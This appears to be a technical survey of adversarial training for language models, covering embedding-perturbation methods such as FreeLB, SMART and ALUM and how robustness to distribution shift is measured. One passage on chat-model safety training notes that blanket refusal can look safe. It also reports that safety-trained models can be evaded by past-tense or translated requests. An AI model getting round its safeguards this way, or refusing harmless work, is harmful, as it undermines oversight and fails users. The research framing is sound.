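# Adversarial training of language models and its effect on out-of-distribution behavior

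## Adversarial training, distribution shift and how each is measured

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model on inputs deliberately altered to make it fail. At each step, an algorithm searches for the small change to a training example that most increases the model's error, and the model then learns from the altered example. The method was developed mainly for image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can turn a right answer into a confident wrong one. Researchers later applied it to language models, first to text classifiers and then to chat models that should refuse dangerous requests however the user words them.

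Many of a language model's failures in use involve no attacker. A classifier trained on film reviews may be given reviews of kettles, or a chat model tuned mostly on English may get a question in Swahili. Such a change in the source of the data is called a distribution shift, and data from the new source are out-of-distribution (OOD). The shift is ordinary when nobody designed it to fool the model. It is hard to tell from the literature whether adversarial training helps with ordinary shifts, partly because researchers measure several different things and call them all robustness.

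### The two objectives

Take a classifier that reads a film review and labels it positive or negative. Ordinary training looks for the parameters that make the average error small:

minimise over θ: E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Here x is the input (the review), y is its correct label, and θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss L increases as the model does worse on the pair (x, y). E is the average over pairs from the data distribution, in practice over the training set. This procedure is standard fine-tuning when it starts from a model already trained on a large body of text.

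Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside the average:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The perturbation δ is what the attacker adds to the input, ‖δ‖ is its size, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size allowed. Size is often measured with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate, or the ℓ2 norm, which is the straight-line length of the whole change. The inner maximisation finds the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss, and the outer minimisation trains the model to reduce that loss. The label y stays fixed throughout, so the method assumes that every input within ε of x has the same correct label as x.

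Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. A fast approximation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss most, and moves the input the full distance ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps and pulls the input back whenever it leaves the budget. With either method, the network then takes a normal training step on the perturbed input. Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that the losses it reached clustered tightly, which suggests that points with much higher loss are hard to find by following gradients.

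If the inner loss is small, no permitted perturbation fools the model on that example. The objective guarantees nothing about inputs outside the perturbation budget. A kettle review differs from a film review by more than a small δ, so any benefit on kettle reviews from adversarial training on film reviews must be a side effect, perhaps because the model has learned to rely on more robust cues.

### Why text needs a different attacker

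An image is a grid of numbers that can each be changed slightly. A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so it cannot be changed by small amounts in the same way. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) starts from this difficulty. A word is usually encoded as a vector with a one in that word's position and zeros elsewhere, and no tiny change to the vector for "dull" produces the vector for "slow" or any other word.

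The network looks up each token's row in an embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers per vocabulary entry, and computes with that row instead of the ones and zeros. The row is called the token's embedding. Tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to end up with nearby embeddings, even if they aren't synonyms. In the baseline model of Miyato and colleagues, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good" because both words fit the same grammatical slots.

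An attacker on text therefore has two options. One is to swap words. A word-substitution attack tries near-synonyms until the classifier errs, and its result is real text that somebody could type. The search is expensive, because a 200-word review with four alternatives for each word has 5²⁰⁰ versions. The other option is to leave the words alone and move their vectors. Miyato and colleagues add to the embeddings the perturbation

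r = −ε g / ‖g‖

where g is the gradient of the log-probability of the correct label with respect to the embeddings, and ‖g‖ is its ℓ2 length. The minus sign points the change toward a lower probability for the right answer. They also rescale all embeddings to a standard size. Otherwise the model could learn very long vectors, next to which a perturbation of length ε would be negligible.

Perturbing a word's embedding takes one gradient computation instead of a search over words, but the resulting vector does not correspond to any word, so an attacker who can only enter text cannot produce it. Miyato and colleagues therefore proposed their method only as regularisation, to stabilise the classifier and reduce overfitting, and not as a defence. Much of the later evidence on text classifiers comes from methods of this kind, so a classifier described as "adversarially trained" is not necessarily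 hard to attack.

### Four things to measure

Suppose the film-review classifier was trained on reviews from IMDb, a film website. Its in-distribution accuracy is the share of IMDb reviews not used in training that it labels correctly. Papers on images usually call this clean accuracy.

To measure accuracy under attack, researchers edit each of the same held-out reviews, within agreed limits, until the model's predicted label changes or the attempts run out. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed. Both figures depend on the attack as much as on the model, since a weak attack leaves accuracy high.

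Measuring a film-review classifier's accuracy under ordinary distribution shift means testing it on unaltered reviews of something else, such as household goods on Amazon. These reviews use different vocabulary, and the same word can imply a different opinion. For example, "predictable" is a complaint about a thriller but praise for a kettle. A classifier could resist every synonym swap on film reviews and still misread words whose implications change in this way.

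Chat models need a further kind of measurement because free text has no single correct label. Adversarial safety training aims to stop the model from complying with harmful requests, and *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) counts either a refusal or a safe alternative as success. According to the same paper, a model that opens every answer with a refusal looks perfectly safe under ordinary evaluation. The refusal rate on harmful requests therefore means little unless evaluators also measure how often the model refuses harmless ones and how well it still does unrelated work such as arithmetic or coding. Attacks on chat models can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary distribution shift. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, report that adversarially trained chat models remain vulnerable to requests put in the past tense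 or translated into another language, changes a person might make without trying to evade a safeguard.

To study ordinary shift in text, researchers need pairs of datasets that share a task but differ in source. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) paired IMDb, which contains long reviews by ordinary viewers, with SST-2, which contains short snippets by professional critics. They also split Yelp restaurant reviews by cuisine, Amazon reviews by product category, and a collection of sentence pairs by genre. They excluded adversarial examples, calling them "often disconnected from real-world performance concerns".

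Pretraining greatly improved out-of-distribution accuracy in their tests. An older recurrent network trained on IMDb scored 89.9% on IMDb and 63.7% on SST-2, while BERT, an early pretrained transformer, scored 91.8% and 87.6%. The models differed by about 2 points on IMDb but about 24 on SST-2. More varied pretraining data seemed to help, while larger models of the same family did not reliably have smaller gaps between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Any benefit from adversarially training a pretrained model has to be in addition to what pretraining already provides.

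The size of the shift also matters. BERT fine-tuned on reviews of American restaurants scored 90.8% on those and between 91.0% and 92.0% on reviews of Chinese, Italian and Japanese ones, so there was almost no loss for a robustness method to reduce. Moving from Amazon reviews of baby clothes to reviews of music lowered its performance sharply. A change in score doesn't isolate the effect of the shift, because one test set may be harder than the other. For example, BERT trained on *Daily Mail* articles answered 48.2% of reading-comprehension questions on that paper exactly right and 51.8% of those on CNN.

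### Effective robustness

Suppose an adversarially trained sentiment classifier beats a standard one on product reviews. It may have become less sensitive to the change of source, or it may just be a better classifier everywhere. The second explanation should be taken seriously because Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that in-distribution and OOD accuracy rise together across a wide range of image models and shifts, with some exceptions. More training data, a new architecture or longer training mostly moves a model along the line relating the two accuracies.

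Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, turned this into a correction. They fit a curve β to models that had no special robustness treatment, so that β(a) is the accuracy under shift to expect from a model with in-distribution accuracy a. Effective robustness is what remains:

ρ = (accuracy under shift) − β(in-distribution accuracy)

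They also measure relative robustness, the raw change in accuracy under shift when the treatment is applied to a given model. A useful treatment should raise both quantities.

An invented example shows why. Suppose three standard classifiers score 86%, 90% and 94% on film reviews and 78%, 83% and 88%, respectively, on product reviews. Each extra percentage point on film reviews then goes with 1.25 extra points on product reviews. Adversarially training the middle classifier could have several outcomes.

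| Classifier (invented figures) | Film reviews | Product reviews | Expected on products | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 90 | 83 | 83 | 0 | – |
| Adversarial, outcome A | 92 | 85.5 | 85.5 | 0 | +2.5 |
| Adversarial, outcome B | 90 | 85 | 83 | +2 | +2 |
| Adversarial, outcome C | 86 | 80 | 78 | +2 | −3 |

Outcome A is a better classifier, which is useful for sorting product reviews, but it shows no particular robustness to distribution shift. B is what advocates of adversarial training hope for. In C, the gap between the two tests narrows, but the model does worse on both. Taori and colleagues found something like C in adversarially trained image models. On a test built from neighbouring video frames, the models' effective robustness averaged +6.7 points, while relative robustness, for models of one common architecture, averaged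 −8.5.

The correction depends on how well the trend line fits. In text the line can fit loosely, as the gap between BERT and the older network shows, so the baseline models should resemble the treated one. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) dealt with this by training each model on subsets of different sizes and interpolating, which let them compare models at equal in-distribution accuracy. Larger models did better than smaller ones on SST-2 but no better on IMDb, so their effective robustness fell. The likely reason is that, although both datasets are about films, SST-2 examples are single sentences and IMDb reviews run to paragraphs.

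One shifted test set is also too few to measure out-of-distribution performance. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets. After they statistically removed the influence of in-distribution accuracy, whether gains on one dataset went with gains on another depended on the model, with no general pattern. One model fine-tuned on the SNLI dataset scored 86.0% on a second dataset and 49.7%, about chance, on a third.

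The calculation is even harder for chat models because they learn from so much text that there is no obvious in-distribution test set. The practical substitute is to compare the model after safety training with the same model before it.

### What image models led people to expect

Research on image models had led people to expect adversarial training to reduce accuracy on clean images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that it could raise clean accuracy when training examples were few but lowered it when the model had the full dataset. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 adversarially trained models with standard ones of the same or a similar architecture and still found a loss of clean accuracy, averaging from 3.5 to 17.5 points across four benchmarks. Results on altered images were mixed. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues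 (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, report gains on random noise and many kinds of blur but losses on fog and contrast, with accuracy on the most severe contrast change falling from 85.66% to 55.29%. Their explanation is that the trained model ignores fine detail, which noise corrupts, and relies on broad patterns of light and shade, which fog corrupts. On new, unaltered photographs, Taori and colleagues found almost no relation between resistance to attack and effective robustness (a correlation of −0.05), though one adversarially trained model gained on both of their measures on a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions.

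In theory, adversarial training can lower accuracy on unperturbed inputs because it limits which features a model can use. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem with one robust feature that matches the label 95% of the time and many weak features that together predict it almost perfectly. A small perturbation can reverse all the weak features, so a robust classifier has to ignore them and can reach only 95% accuracy.

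Under distribution shift, a model can also fail by relying on spurious features, which correlate with the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show that adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget makes a linear model rely more on such features, because the attacker must then divide the budget among more features. In their experiments, adversarially trained image classifiers also relied more on backgrounds. However, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, show with theory and synthetic data that ℓ∞ perturbations can reduce reliance on spurious features when the training data are only moderately biased or the genuine feature is easy to pick out.

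These findings don't settle the question for text. Fine-tuned classifiers often have few labelled examples, the condition under which Tsipras and colleagues saw a benefit, but Miyato and colleagues use an ℓ2 budget, which worries Moayeri and colleagues. In their survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) present adversarial training as a technique "used to improve OOD generalization". They reason that repeated training on worst cases smooths decision boundaries, making them less sensitive to shifts in the input. This is plausible for shifts about as small as the budget, but it needs evidence for larger ones. For language models, they cite FreeLB, a method that perturbs embeddings, as improving generalization in most scenarios, but they don't separate scores on held-out text from scores under shift.

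## 2016 to 2020: perturbing word embeddings raises ordinary test scores

FreeLB, the method the survey cites, is one of several techniques that perturb word embeddings during classifier training. Miyato and colleagues started this work in 2016 with recurrent networks. By 2020 other researchers, mostly at Microsoft, had extended the idea to pretrained transformers and reported higher scores on most of the standard tests of the time. The researchers wanted better accuracy on ordinary held-out text, and protection from attackers was at most a secondary aim.

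### From defence to regulariser

Early evidence that adversarial training could also improve ordinary accuracy came from image classification. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a network to read handwritten digits on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. It misclassified 17.9% of attacked images, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network without adversarial training. On clean images, its error rate averaged 0.78%, compared with 1.14% for a standard network of the same size and 0.94% for a smaller one. The larger standard network was overfitting slightly, so the attacks seem to have acted as a regulariser.

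For text, Miyato and colleagues dropped the defence and kept the regulariser. They first trained a recurrent network to predict the next word on all the text they had, labelled or not, and then fine-tuned it as a classifier. Their method rescales each embedding by subtracting the average embedding and dividing by the standard deviation, with frequent words counting for more in both. Joining a review's rescaled embeddings end to end gives one long vector s, to which the method adds the one-step perturbation r of length ε. The network then updates its parameters to reduce

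−log p(y | s) − log p(y | s + r)

which is the ordinary loss plus the loss on the perturbed review. The update treats r as a constant.

### A worked example

For example, suppose a logistic classifier takes two input numbers, which could be two coordinates of an embedding. Its weights are w = (2, −1), the input is x = (0.5, 0.2) and the correct label is +1. The score is w·x = 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−0.8)) ≈ 0.371.

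With a budget of ε = 0.1 in ℓ2 length, the most harmful perturbation points directly against the weights:

r = −0.1 × (2, −1)/√5 ≈ (−0.089, 0.045)

A perturbation in the worst direction lowers the score by ε‖w‖ = 0.1 × 2.236 ≈ 0.224, to 0.576, and raises the loss to about 0.446. A perturbation of the same length in a random direction sometimes lowers the score and sometimes raises it, so the effects nearly cancel and the average loss is about 0.374. The worst direction adds 0.075 to the loss, while a random one adds 0.003 on average, about 28 times less. In the thousands of dimensions of a real review's embeddings, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient. Researchers have still disagreed about whether random noise is good enough in practice.

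Adversarial training regularises a linear classifier by penalising large weights, because training on the worst perturbation is the same as training with the score reduced by ε‖w‖. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the equivalent formula for a budget on each coordinate and pointed out that the penalty fades once the classifier is confident. If the score in the example were 5 instead of 0.8, the same perturbation would add less than 0.002 to the loss. They also warned that adversarial training will make a model that already underfits its training data fit them even worse.

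### Perturbations that need no label

Computing r requires the correct label, and most text has none. Virtual adversarial training, which Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, introduced for images, uses the model's own current prediction instead. It looks for the perturbation within the budget that maximises

KL[ p(· | s) ‖ p(· | s + r) ]

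The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The virtual method finds the perturbation that causes the largest divergence, then trains the model to reduce that divergence, on both labelled and unlabelled text. In the worked example, the perturbation that lowers the score by 0.224 produces a divergence of 0.0055, and the opposite perturbation, which raises the score by 0.224, produces 0.0052. The method therefore penalises sensitivity in both directions, although only one of them makes the right answer less likely.

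The perturbation can't be found from the gradient at r = 0, because the divergence is at its minimum there and the gradient is zero. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, instead take a tiny random step, compute the gradient at that point, and rescale it to length ε. This is one round of the power method, a standard way to find the direction in which a function curves most. In their experiments, more rounds did not substantially improve the results. They estimate that the method takes at most three times as much computation as standard training.

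Miyato and colleagues compared the two methods on text against the same network trained without perturbations. The table shows error rates in per cent.

| Test set | Baseline | Adversarial | Virtual | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 7.39 | 6.21 | 5.91 | 6.09 |
| Amazon electronics reviews | 6.24 | 5.61 | 5.54 | 5.40 |
| Reuters news topics | 7.40 | 7.12 | 7.05 | 6.97 |
| Wikipedia page categories | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.76 | – |
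| Rotten Tomatoes film snippets | 17.9 | 16.8 | 19.1 | 16.6 |

On IMDb, the virtual method removed a fifth of the errors, or 370 mistakes in 25,000 reviews. Some of its advantage may come from the 50,000 unlabelled reviews it could use during fine-tuning, but it also did slightly better on the Wikipedia pages, where there was no unlabelled text.

Rotten Tomatoes is the exception. It has only about 9,600 labelled training snippets, and Miyato and colleagues added 7.9 million unlabelled film reviews from Amazon. They suspect that the loss on the unlabelled reviews overwhelmed the loss on the labelled snippets, so the network learned to give stable answers at the expense of correct ones. Although the Amazon reviews came from a different source, the test snippets came from the same source as the labelled training snippets, so this was not a test of distribution shift.

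Training also changed which words had similar embeddings. "Bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good" in the baseline model, but only the 19th after adversarial training and the 21st after virtual adversarial training. If two words of opposite meaning have nearby embeddings, a small perturbation can almost turn one into the other, so the model can reduce its loss by moving them apart. This could plausibly help on other kinds of review too, since "good" and "bad" are opposites in most of them, but Miyato and colleagues tested each classifier only on data from the source it was trained on.

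### FreeLB: using every step of the search

Pretrained transformers such as BERT and its successor RoBERTa soon replaced recurrent networks. Researchers compared these transformers on GLUE (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a set of nine English language-understanding tasks assembled from existing datasets. A website computes the GLUE score, an average over the tasks, using some labels that have never been public.

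Projected gradient descent is expensive, because it needs a forward and a backward pass for each step but trains the model only on the final perturbation. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, noticed that each of those backward passes can also produce a gradient for the model's parameters at almost no extra cost. Their method, whose name is short for "free large-batch", keeps these gradients:

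1. Start from a small random perturbation δ of the embeddings X.
2. Run the model on X + δ. One backward pass gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters and with respect to δ.
3. Add 1/K of the parameter gradient to a running total.
4. Move δ a distance α along its own gradient, and pull it back if its length exceeds ε.
5. After K rounds of steps 2 to 4, update the parameters once, using the running total.

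The result resembles training on a batch K times as large, with K different perturbations of each sentence. An earlier shortcut, FreeAT, updates the parameters in every round, so each perturbation targets a model that has already changed. FreeLB avoids this by updating the parameters only after the last round.

The method is "free" only in comparison with projected gradient descent. Zhu and colleagues used K = 2 on the four larger GLUE tasks for which they list settings and K = 3 on the four smaller ones, so each update needs two or three times as many passes as standard fine-tuning. With K = 2, the search for a worst case is short, covering only a random starting point and a second point one step away.

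Dropout switches off a random set of the network's units at each pass, so successive ascent steps would normally attack slightly different networks. FreeLB avoids this by keeping the same units off for all K steps. On RTE, a small task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, median accuracy over five runs was 85.6% with standard fine-tuning, 87.1% with FreeLB and fresh dropout at each step, and 88.1% with FreeLB and fixed dropout.

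FreeLB raised BERT-base's GLUE test score from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8. Both RoBERTa scores come from ensembles, and FreeLB's used seven models for each task. BERT-base gained 3.7 points on RTE and 2.4 on CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognize grammatical sentences, but lost about a point on MRPC, a paraphrase task. Gains on question answering were similar in size to the overall GLUE gains. Accuracy on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, rose from 64.4% to 65.4%. On CommonsenseQA, FreeLB gained 1.25 points over Zhu and colleagues' own baseline on the development set, the labelled examples used for choosing settings. On the test set, a single model scored only 0.1 points above the published RoBERTa result.

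Zhu and colleagues attribute the gains to smoothness. They ran a 2,000-step attack on the embeddings of development examples from three tasks and measured how far the loss could rise. The median increase was 1.7 to 4.4 times as large for standard fine-tuning as for FreeLB. However, the smoother model didn't always score higher. On MRPC, the FreeLB model in this comparison was much smoother than the standard one but scored half a point lower (91.2 against 91.7). On CoLA, a model trained with ordinary projected gradient descent was about 20 times as sensitive as the standard one but scored almost a point higher.

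### SMART: a smoothness penalty and a brake on updates

*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) instead targets overfitting during fine-tuning. A pretrained model has hundreds of millions of parameters and a fine-tuning task may have only a few thousand examples, so the model can fit those examples too closely and lose some of what it learned in pretraining. SMART adds two terms to the loss to prevent this.

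The first is a smoothness penalty, a slightly modified form of virtual adversarial training. It adds the divergences, in both directions, between the model's predictions on x and on the worst nearby x̃. The search for x̃ starts from random noise and takes one gradient step. Each coordinate can change by at most 0.00001. For a 100-token input to RoBERTa-large, which uses 1,024 numbers per token, this limits the length of the whole perturbation to about 0.003. FreeLB's limits on the eight listed GLUE tasks are much larger, between 0.15 and 0.6.

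The second term limits each update. At step t + 1, training minimises

F(θ) + μ × (average divergence between the predictions of θ and θₜ on the training examples)

where F is the task loss plus the smoothness penalty, θₜ stands for the previous parameters and μ sets the strength of the brake. Parameters may change a lot as long as the predictions don't. In practice, SMART compares the new predictions with those of a running average of earlier parameters, which is steadier than the last set alone.

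In *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) counted forward and backward passes and found that SMART and FreeLB each need at least twice the computation of standard fine-tuning.

A single RoBERTa-large trained with SMART scored 88.4 on the GLUE test, compared with 88.5 for the standard RoBERTa ensemble. Adding multi-task training, in which one model learns several tasks together, raised the score to 89.9. T5, which has about 30 times as many parameters, scored 89.7. But the 89.9 entry mixes single models with ensembles and uses extra augmented data, so SMART accounts for only part of the gain.

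Jiang and colleagues also removed each term in turn, using BERT-base and the development sets. On MNLI, a large task of judging whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, standard fine-tuning scored 84.5% and SMART 85.6%. Without the smoothness penalty, which is the adversarial part of SMART, the score was 84.8%, so most of the gain depended on that penalty. The most striking improvement in the experiment was on RTE, where the score rose from 63.5% to 71.2%. Nearly all of that gain remained without the adversarial perturbation, when the score was 70.8%.

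### ALUM: perturbations during pretraining

FreeLB and SMART act only during fine-tuning. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, moved the perturbations into pretraining, where BERT learns to fill in words that have been masked out of ordinary text. Their method, ALUM, minimises

(loss on the masked words) + α × (largest divergence between the predictions on x and on x + δ)

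The second term is again the virtual one, which is preferable in pretraining because several words may fit a blank equally well, making the "correct" word a noisy label. Requiring consistent predictions under perturbation therefore makes more sense than requiring that one word. Liu and colleagues set α to 10 in pretraining and 1 in fine-tuning. They left out SMART's limit on updates because it was slow and largely unnecessary if the model first trained normally for a while.

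Liu and colleagues pretrained BERT-base on Wikipedia for a million steps, using ALUM only in the second half. An adversarial step needs two more forward passes and one more backward pass than a standard step. Aghajanyan and colleagues count a backward pass as two forward passes, and by that count an adversarial step takes a little over twice as much compute as a standard one. To allow for this, Liu and colleagues trained a control model in the standard way for 1.6 million steps, which took about as long as the ALUM run.

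Additional training time accounted for about half of ALUM's apparent gain on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test scored by the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Ordinary BERT scored 88.5, the control 89.6 and ALUM 90.8. On MNLI the three scores were 84.5, 85.0 and 85.8. RoBERTa-large had already been trained on so much text that 100,000 further steps of standard pretraining raised its MNLI score only from 90.2 to 90.3, while the same number of steps with ALUM raised it to 90.9.

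Liu and colleagues published no GLUE test score for ALUM, so the three methods can be compared most closely on the development sets. The figures below are for RoBERTa-large, and the ALUM model received standard fine-tuning after adversarial pre-training. CoLA's score is a correlation multiplied by 100, and the others are accuracies.

| | MNLI | SST-2 | CoLA | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 393,000 | 67,000 | 8,500 | 2,500 |
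| Standard fine-tuning | 90.2 | 96.4 | 68.0 | 86.6 |
| FreeLB | 90.6 | 96.8 | 71.1 | 88.1 |
| SMART | 91.1 | 96.9 | 70.6 | 92.0 |
| ALUM | 90.9 | 96.6 | 68.2 | 87.3 |

### How far to trust the gains

No method gains more than a point on the two large tasks. The big improvements are on CoLA and RTE, which have few training examples. One would expect this from a regulariser, and it fits Tsipras and colleagues' finding that adversarial training helped image models when data were scarce.

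Scores are also least reliable on small tasks. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-large hundreds of times on each of four GLUE tasks, changing only the random seeds, which set the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer. The best run on RTE scored 77.3%, about 7 points above earlier published results for the same model. The standard deviation across runs was only 0.3 points on SST-2 but 6.9 on RTE, partly because some runs failed altogether. RTE's development set has just 277 examples, so SMART's 7.7-point gain there with BERT-base amounts to 21 more correct answers. Choosing a lucky seed could produce a difference of that size. FreeLB's figures depend less on lucky seeds because they are medians over five seeds.

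The baseline may also have been too weak. Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large without perturbations, but trained it for longer and corrected a known fault in how people were using the optimiser. Its CoLA score rose from 68.0 to 69.4, nearly halfway to FreeLB's 71.1, and its SST-2 score reached 96.9, slightly above FreeLB's. The comparison favours standard fine-tuning, because they reported the best of ten runs while the FreeLB figures are medians. Even so, more careful ordinary training could probably have produced some of the gains that adversarial training gave in 2019.

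### Tests designed to fool a model

SMART and ALUM also raised scores on adversarial test sets. The most prominent was ANLI, for which people wrote sentence pairs that the best models of the time got wrong. *The Microsoft Toolkit of Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that standard RoBERTa-large scored 53.7% on ANLI's development set and 49.7% on its test set. SMART scored 57.1% on both, and ALUM scored 57.7% and 57.0%. The toolkit also gave other developers a ready-made option for adversarial training.

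ALUM's gain is more than 7 points on the test set but only 3 to 4 on the development set. The baseline figures came from ANLI's creators, so differences in training set-up may account for some of the improvement. Liu and colleagues trained their own BERT-base control for the same length of time as ALUM, and against it ALUM gained 2.3 points on the test set. All these models were fine-tuned on data that included ANLI's training examples, so the test questions were hard but came from a familiar source.

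Adversarial SQuAD is more informative about unfamiliar input because it inserts a distracting sentence into each passage, a far larger change than any of the embedding budgets permits. In the harder version, ordinary BERT-base scored 54.0, the control 56.2 and ALUM 60.4. ALUM's gain over the control was 4.2 points, compared with 1.2 on unaltered SQuAD. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most sensible ending to a short description from options that include wrong endings picked to mislead models, ALUM scored 44.0% and the control 40.3%. RoBERTa-large gained much less on HellaSwag's test set, from 85.2% to 85.6%. Perturbing embeddings evidently can help with some changes outside the budget, though the changes in Adversarial SQuAD were still designed to cause errors.

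### How little ordinary shift the tests contained

Most GLUE test examples come from the same source as the training examples, with a few exceptions. CoLA's test set mixes sentences from familiar and unfamiliar sources but has a single score for both. The question-pair task has a different balance of labels in its test set than in its training set. MNLI is the most useful because it has separate scores for "matched" text, from the genres in the training data, and "mismatched" text, from other genres.

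Jiang and colleagues noticed that SMART scored higher on mismatched than on matched text, but their conclusion that it "alleviates the domain shifting issue" is too strong. Standard BERT-base scored 84.5% on matched and 84.4% on mismatched development text, so there was hardly any loss to alleviate. On the test set, the RoBERTa model trained with SMART scored slightly lower on mismatched text (90.8%) than on matched text (91.0%).

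A comparison of the published results gives weak evidence that adversarial training raises test scores more on mismatched text than on matched text.

| Method and model | Matched | Mismatched | Difference in gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB, BERT-base, test | 84.6 → 85.7 | 83.4 → 84.6 | +0.1 |
| FreeLB, RoBERTa-large ensemble, test | 90.8 → 91.1 | 90.2 → 90.7 | +0.2 |
| SMART, BERT-base, development | 84.5 → 85.6 | 84.4 → 86.0 | +0.5 |
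| ALUM against its control, BERT-base, development | 85.0 → 85.8 | 84.8 → 86.1 | +0.5 |

The difference has the same sign in all four rows, but none of the four differences would be convincing alone, because each half of the test set has roughly 10,000 examples and half a point is about 50 answers. The differences are also consistent with a trend line whose slope is slightly above one, in which case effective robustness would be close to zero.

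Two other experiments used text from a new source, but they are not tests of ordinary shift because the models first trained on labelled examples from that source. Liu and colleagues applied ALUM's BERT to biomedical text, which is very unlike Wikipedia. It found the names of genes and diseases better than ordinary BERT did, by 0.8 to 2.3 points on three datasets, but the comparison left out the control with equal training time. Jiang and colleagues report a "domain adaptation" experiment in which a multi-task model learns a new sentence-pair dataset from a small sample of its labelled examples. With 549 examples from SNLI, BERT scored 52.5%, multi-task training raised this to 82.1%, and adding SMART raised it to 82.7%. Researchers did not put FreeLB through demanding tests without such examples, as when a film-review classifier is given its first kettle review, until later.

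## 2020 to 2026: does the perturbation have to be the worst one?

FreeLB, SMART and ALUM use extra computation to search for a harmful perturbation. If random noise raised scores as much, the search would be unnecessary, and the gains would not be evidence for worst-case training in particular. Several researchers have tested this by replacing the search with random noise. Their results are also relevant to why perturbing embeddings tends to raise accuracy on text, while perturbing pixels usually lowers it on images.

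### Why text might differ from images

Zhu and colleagues cite accuracy losses of up to 10% and 15% from adversarial training on two standard image benchmarks. Part of the difference probably comes from how researchers choose the perturbation budget, ε. To defend an image classifier, they have to allow for changes an attacker could make unnoticed, even if accuracy suffers. Miyato and colleagues were not defending against an attacker, so they tuned ε on validation data. Tuning can reduce the budget until it does little harm. A small budget also makes it more likely that the label is still correct for the perturbed sentence.

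The perturbations may also help by smoothing the loss, so that similar inputs get similar predictions, or by making it harder to overfit a small dataset. Fine-tuning can damage useful features the model learned in pretraining, and a stability penalty might protect them. Noise could plausibly do all of these things. The argument for using an attacker is that it finds the directions in which the model is least smooth, which noise mostly misses.

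### The first noise controls

Miyato and colleagues called it a "common misconception" that adversarial training is equivalent to training on noisy examples. To test this, they replaced the adversarial perturbations with Gaussian noise. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) re-implemented their methods and repeated the comparison on IMDb. The table shows error rates in per cent.

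| Test | No perturbation | Random | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, labelled reviews only | 7.39 | 7.20 | 6.21 |
| IMDb, with unlabelled reviews | 7.39 | 6.78 | 5.91 |
| Wikipedia page categories | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| IMDb, labelled only (2018) | 7.05 | 6.74 | 6.12 |
| IMDb, with unlabelled (2018) | 7.05 | 6.44 | 5.69 |

Noise produced between a sixth and just under half of the improvement. It also changed the embeddings less, with "bad" still the sixth-nearest neighbour of "good".

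Noise is weaker because a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient. Noise typically changes the classifier's score only 1/√n as much as the worst direction does, where n is the number of coordinates (102,400 for a 100-token input to RoBERTa-large). The KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so it is about n times smaller for random noise.

### R3F: SMART without the attacker

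In 2020, Aghajanyan and colleagues nevertheless removed the attacker from SMART. Their method, R3F, minimises

L(θ) + λ × { KL[p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x + z)] + KL[p(· | x + z) ‖ p(· | x)] }

where x stands for the embeddings and z is random noise, either normal with standard deviation σ or uniform between −σ and σ. They set σ to 0.00001. A variant, R4F, also divides each weight matrix in the final classification layers by its largest singular value, so that those layers cannot magnify changes in the features below them. An R3F update costs a third more than a standard one, whereas SMART and FreeLB at least double the cost.

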